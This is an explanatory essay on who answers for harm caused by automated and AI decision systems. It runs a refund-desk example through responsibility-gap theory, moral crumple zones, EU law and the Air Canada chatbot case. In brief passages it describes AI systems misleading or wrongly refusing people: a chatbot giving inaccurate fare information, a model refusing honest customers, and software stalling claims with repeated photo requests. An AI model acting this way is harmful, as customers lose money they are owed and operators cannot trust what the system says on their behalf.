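Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty, and it doesn't always require fault. Under strict liability, a causal connection can be enough. The law may also hold someone liable who did nothing wrong but can afford to pay. Criminal responsibility usually requires more. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists these further requirements as knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

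The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose a penalty. Cooper and colleagues take four questions from his work: who answers, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The third question can be hard to answer. If the refund desk turns down honest customers from one town twice as often as those from elsewhere, the shop may owe an explanation only to those it refused, or to everyone in the town who faced the higher risk of refusal.

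To compare theories of responsibility, suppose an honest customer's $40 serving dish arrives in pieces and she doesn't get a full refund. Each of the four refund desks could cause this in a different way.

| Desk | What goes wrong | Who or what made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | The dish was a present, she claims on day 35, and the date rule refuses her | The manager, when she wrote the rule |
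| Partial program | The desk keeps asking for photos until day 30, when the date rule refuses her | A search chose the photo requests, and the manager wrote the date rule |
| Goal only | A language model refuses her because her message resembles false claims | The model, using a goal the manager wrote |
| With approval | The software proposes half the price, and a clerk agrees after a glance at the photo | The software and the clerk |

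### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, partly because of what she called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, those closest to the harm often aren't the ones who made the decision behind it. She described three other barriers: people excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", they blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

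Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, explain how so many people come to be involved in one system. A company may have nobody in charge of all its development decisions, while separate teams write different parts of a program. The program then depends on other companies' software and on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, define the task, pick the model and monitor the results. Many developers also start with another company's general-purpose model, which adds the many people who worked on that model.

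The rules-only desk involves the fewest people in each decision. If the manager who wrote the date rule still runs the desk, the customer with the broken dish knows whom to ask.

At the desk that uses the partial program, the customer lost her money because of how the program's hand-written and trained parts worked together, and perhaps nobody had the job of checking that. The engineer who trained the software can truthfully say that it never refuses anybody, and the manager that she never told it to ask for a third photo.

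Even more people are involved in the goal-only desk's decisions, although the manager may have written only one sentence. One company trained the model, another wrote the software around it, and somebody at the shop connected it to the payment system. Adding an approval step also involves the clerk, who is the easiest to find because they handle the claim last.

Blame can be hard to divide when many people are involved, but it doesn't disappear. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a ready-made model as a solvable technical problem. The shop can also answer the customer before it finishes dividing the blame, by naming one person to answer for the whole desk.

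The excuse about bugs has changed since 1996. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they expected. A refund desk with that accuracy would make 60 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The supplier may be right that it couldn't have prevented a particular mistake, but people decided that 94% was good enough and what those 60 customers could do about the mistakes, and they can explain those decisions.

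### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a decision, there are too many candidates for blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes the more radical claim that there may be no candidate at all. He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she has control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

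The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Matthias applies this even to candles, whose "manual" is common knowledge. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects that from a candle.

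A machine that learns while people use it has no such manual. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building, and the manufacturer could no longer predict what it would do. A proof that average waiting times would eventually fall does not rule out a single very long wait. Trial-and-error learning also makes some errors unavoidable, because the machine has to try things that may not work.

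Matthias describes how the programmer gradually changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". A coder writes every line and is responsible for every mistake. Someone who trains a neural network can test its behaviour but can't read what it has learned. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the code, so the programmer doesn't write the program at all. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

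The rules-only desk has no such gap, because the manager is the coder. The gap at the partial program's desk is small, because the manager listed the three possible actions herself, though she couldn't predict which one the search would choose for each kind of claim. There are only 24 combinations of file and action, so she could have asked what would happen if the desk kept making each choice. She would probably have noticed the endless photos.

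The goal-only desk fits his argument best, since nobody listed what it might do. But a language model with fixed weights differs somewhat from the lift, because the manager can test it on old claims first and expect broadly similar behaviour until the supplier changes the model or its instructions.

Matthias considers having a person make the final decision when a machine diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects this remedy because the machine is meant for places that have no expert to check it. A crockery shop can usually find a clerk to make the final decision, but this closes the responsibility gap only if she can judge the claim.

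Much of the argument depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. The manager could have known that the model would refuse some honest customers, because every refund desk does, but she couldn't have known that it would refuse this customer a refund for the serving dish.

### Choosing to deploy

For some critics of the responsibility gap, that general knowledge is enough to make a person responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't predict the result, but she can't blame the coin for it either, because she took responsibility for deciding that way. A manager who connects an unpredictable model to the payment system has done something similar, except that her customers bear part of the risk.

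Roorda argues for weapons that select their own targets. In his view, commanders can control such a weapon without approving each attack, as long as they follow proper procedures when they decide to use it. If they use it in conditions it can't handle, responsibility traces back to that decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a system from a distance, but doubt that a procedure guarantees this control. The commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the laws of war on that battlefield, the risk of an enemy tampering with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. She may be unable to do this even if it is her official duty.

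Matthias anticipates part of the criticism in a footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The lack of an alternative is a reasonable defence for a vehicle on Mars, which can't wait twenty minutes for each instruction, but a much weaker one for a shop that could have kept its seven rules or paid a clerk.

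Feng and colleagues argue that developers also choose how much autonomy an agent has. If that is right, developers can't treat the agent's independence as something that simply happened.

A shop that chooses to deploy a system therefore seems to owe the customer an explanation and payment, but that choice doesn't settle who is to blame. Suppose the manager tested the model on 2,000 old claims, limited what it could do and gave customers a way to reach a person, while the supplier hid a fault it knew about. Blaming the manager for that fault would be unfair, even though the shop should still pay the customer her $40.

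The same reasoning applies to the other desks. The manager must answer for the date rule because she chose to run it, even if she copied it from another shop. She must also answer for the options she gave the partial program. At the approval desk, she chose the software and set the clerk's workload, so questions about a careless approval should go to her before they go to the clerk.

### The moral crumple zone

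In practice, people often question the clerk first. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. This protects the system at the expense of the nearest human.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was an Airbus, and its computers normally overrode any move by the pilot that would take it outside its safe limits. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the plane switched to a mode without that protection.

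One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. He could have recovered by pointing the nose down. At one point, two pilots were moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

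The French investigators found a combination of causes, including the feedback the plane gave the crew and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. The second half of a CNN story mentioned that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but hadn't yet replaced those on this plane.

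Elish finds the same pattern in certification. Under the standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and no certificate covers how well the two work together. If they work together badly, only the pilot can officially be found to have failed.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, and she doesn't think operators always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. Its operators had no way to see the malfunction, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry. Elish's evidence comes largely from American news coverage, so it is a better guide to public opinion than to court rulings.

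The clerk who approved paying half the price of the serving dish is an obvious crumple zone. The shop's records show her name next to the payment but may not show that she had thirty seconds to decide and couldn't see the customer's message. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so a manager who relies on quick approvals should expect some bad ones.

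The other desks can have crumple zones too. At the rules-only desk, the crumple zone may be the employee who answers the phone and has to defend a date rule she can't change. At the partial program's desk, it may be the engineer who ran the training, although the manager chose the options. The goal-only desk may have nobody nearby, so people are likely to blame the computer, or to blame the customer for writing a suspicious message.

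### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define when a person has real control over an automated system. Someone who just presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but has very little control. They propose two necessary conditions for real control, which they developed for weapons but also apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars.

*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The system must also be one that would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photos did not meet this requirement. It was accurate only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A refund model that learned to treat messages sent at night as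 less credible would have the same fault, even if it did well on old claims.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets both requirements, even though everyone has good intentions.

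| Desk | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Fails for the present, because the rule takes no account of when the customer opened the box | Met if the manager understands her rules and accepts that she answers for them |
| Partial program | Limited by the facts and options that the manager included | Met only if somebody understands how the fixed rules and the learned choices combine |
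| Goal only | Possible, because the model can read an explanation, but hard to verify | Fails if the manager trusts the supplier and the supplier leaves the risks to her |
| With approval | Depends on what the clerk can see and change | Fails if the clerk accepts responsibility without knowing the software's weaknesses, and nobody else meets both parts |

The rules-only desk does best on tracing but badly on tracking, and the goal-only desk may do the opposite. A manager who replaces her rules with a model could therefore make better decisions for customers but find it harder to say who controls those decisions.

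Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. If the manager deliberately built a desk to wear customers down with requests for photos, it would respond to her reasons and she would understand its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count it as under human control, so she would be to blame.

Their conditions also leave people to judge whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. The manager might think the date rule responds well enough to the shop's reasons, while the customer thinks it doesn't respond to hers, and the conditions can't settle that disagreement.

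They are more useful for planning. Somebody who knows she will have to answer for a system has a reason to look for its faults beforehand, and its designers shouldn't make that needlessly hard. People can also change the system's surroundings. A city could give self-driving cars a separate lane if they can't deal safely with cyclists, and the shop could start the thirty days on 26 December for orders placed in the weeks before Christmas.

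### When a score counts as the decision

Courts and lawmakers also have to work out where a decision was made, because rights and duties depend on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

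The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to meet her payment obligations, and a lender then refused her a loan. Formally, SCHUFA had supplied the score and the lender had made the decision.

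The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

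The same reasoning would apply to a clerk who follows a supplier's fraud score in nearly every case. The supplier's score could count as the decision, even though the clerk makes the final click. Article 22 might not protect the customer with the broken dish, because a $40 refund may be too small to affect anybody "significantly". A person who loses her unemployment benefit would have a much stronger case.

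In February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court ruled that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied to a person's data, in a form that person can understand. A complicated formula isn't enough. For the refund desk, "your order date and two earlier claims lowered your score" would be more useful than a list of the network's weights.

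In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 that would make it easier to automate decisions about contracts. A company that relies on the contract exception should check which wording is in force.

### Duties to oversee and to pay

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

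This would help keep the clerk from becoming a crumple zone, because it places duties on the companies that design her screen and set up her job. But a company could meet the design requirements while she still approves almost every decision, even though she can reverse them.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The later date is for AI in products EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

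An ordinary refund desk probably isn't high-risk, and one that only carries out rules written by people may not count as AI, because the Act's introductory text excludes such systems. A European agency that copied Robodebt's averaging rule might therefore have no duties under Article 14, while an agency that trained a network to do the same job could have many. Robodebt's rule was readable and still harmed hundreds of thousands of people, so whether a system counts as AI is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs.

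The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which is close to a reply to Matthias.

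The directive wouldn't help his executive, though, because it covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. If an adaptive lift broke someone's arm, they could claim against the manufacturer. The executive who missed his meeting couldn't claim under these rules, and neither could a customer who missed out on a $40 refund.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claims case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page on the same website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

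Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but its reasoning easily applies to the goal-only refund desk. If its model generates a message promising a customer $40, the shop will have trouble arguing that the promise wasn't its own.

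California has put a similar idea into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and defendants can argue that their system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

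So the law doesn't let people shift blame to the computer, but it keeps the question of foresight that troubled Matthias. A supplier might still persuade a court that it couldn't have foreseen how a shop would use its model. That would be harder if the supplier's own tests had shown the same failure a month earlier.

### What to keep on file

Such arguments often depend on whether anyone kept a record of those tests. Liu and colleagues include documentation and audit logs among the controls for even the agents in their lowest risk tier. A log of actions alone won't be enough, because many of the decisions at the refund desk came before a claim arrived.

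| Arrangement | Keep when setting it up | Keep for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Each rule's author, version, start date and purpose | The facts in the file, the version in force and the rule that applied |
| Partial program | Who left each choice open and why, which options she allowed, and which she rejected | The option chosen and the estimated value of the others |
| Goal and search | The goal, the proxy score and its weights, who approved them, and the system's tools and limits | The model version, everything the model received, and every action it took |
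| Human approval | Who may approve, what training they had and how much time they get | The proposal, exactly what the screen showed, the time taken and the answer |

It is easy to forget to record which version of a rule was applied. If the manager extends the limit from 30 days to 45 in March, somebody who investigates a February complaint needs the old rule. Without it, the refusal will look like a software error, and an engineer may waste a day looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

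A partial program needs a record of the options the manager left out as well as the choices she left open. If she notes that phone calls cost too much at $5 each, a colleague can check the figure later. Without that note, nobody can tell whether she rejected phone calls or never considered them.

The person who approves a proxy score should sign a short statement of what it omits. For the refund desk, the statement might read, "This score doesn't count honest customers who give up." She may still approve the score because the shop has nothing better, but she can't say later that the problem was unforeseeable. The statement also gives her a good reason to check how many customers are giving up.

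Agents that deal with other agents need to be identifiable. Liu and colleagues refer to proposals for agent identifiers and activity logs, and for protocols that let an agent prove what authority a person has given it. Suppose the shop's agent pays a claim after a courier's agent confirms that a parcel was damaged. If that information was wrong, the shop may need identifiers to show whether it came from the courier. The courier may also need a record of authority to show that it had permission to share the photo.

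A log entry such as "approved, 14:02" lets the shop blame the clerk without showing whether she deserves it. The shop should save the photo, the messages and the proposal as they appeared on her screen, along with anything she was not shown. If the log shows 60 approvals in half an hour, the manager will have to explain the workload before she asks the clerk about one serving dish.

Failing to keep records can also hurt a company. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it doesn't comply. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The refund desk should keep its records for at least as long as customers can complain, and then delete the photos and messages it no longer needs, since they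 are personal data.

An automatic refusal has no clerk's name on it, so the shop should add the name of the person who answers for the rule or model used to refuse the claim. The shop should also make sure that this person has the authority to reverse the refusal.
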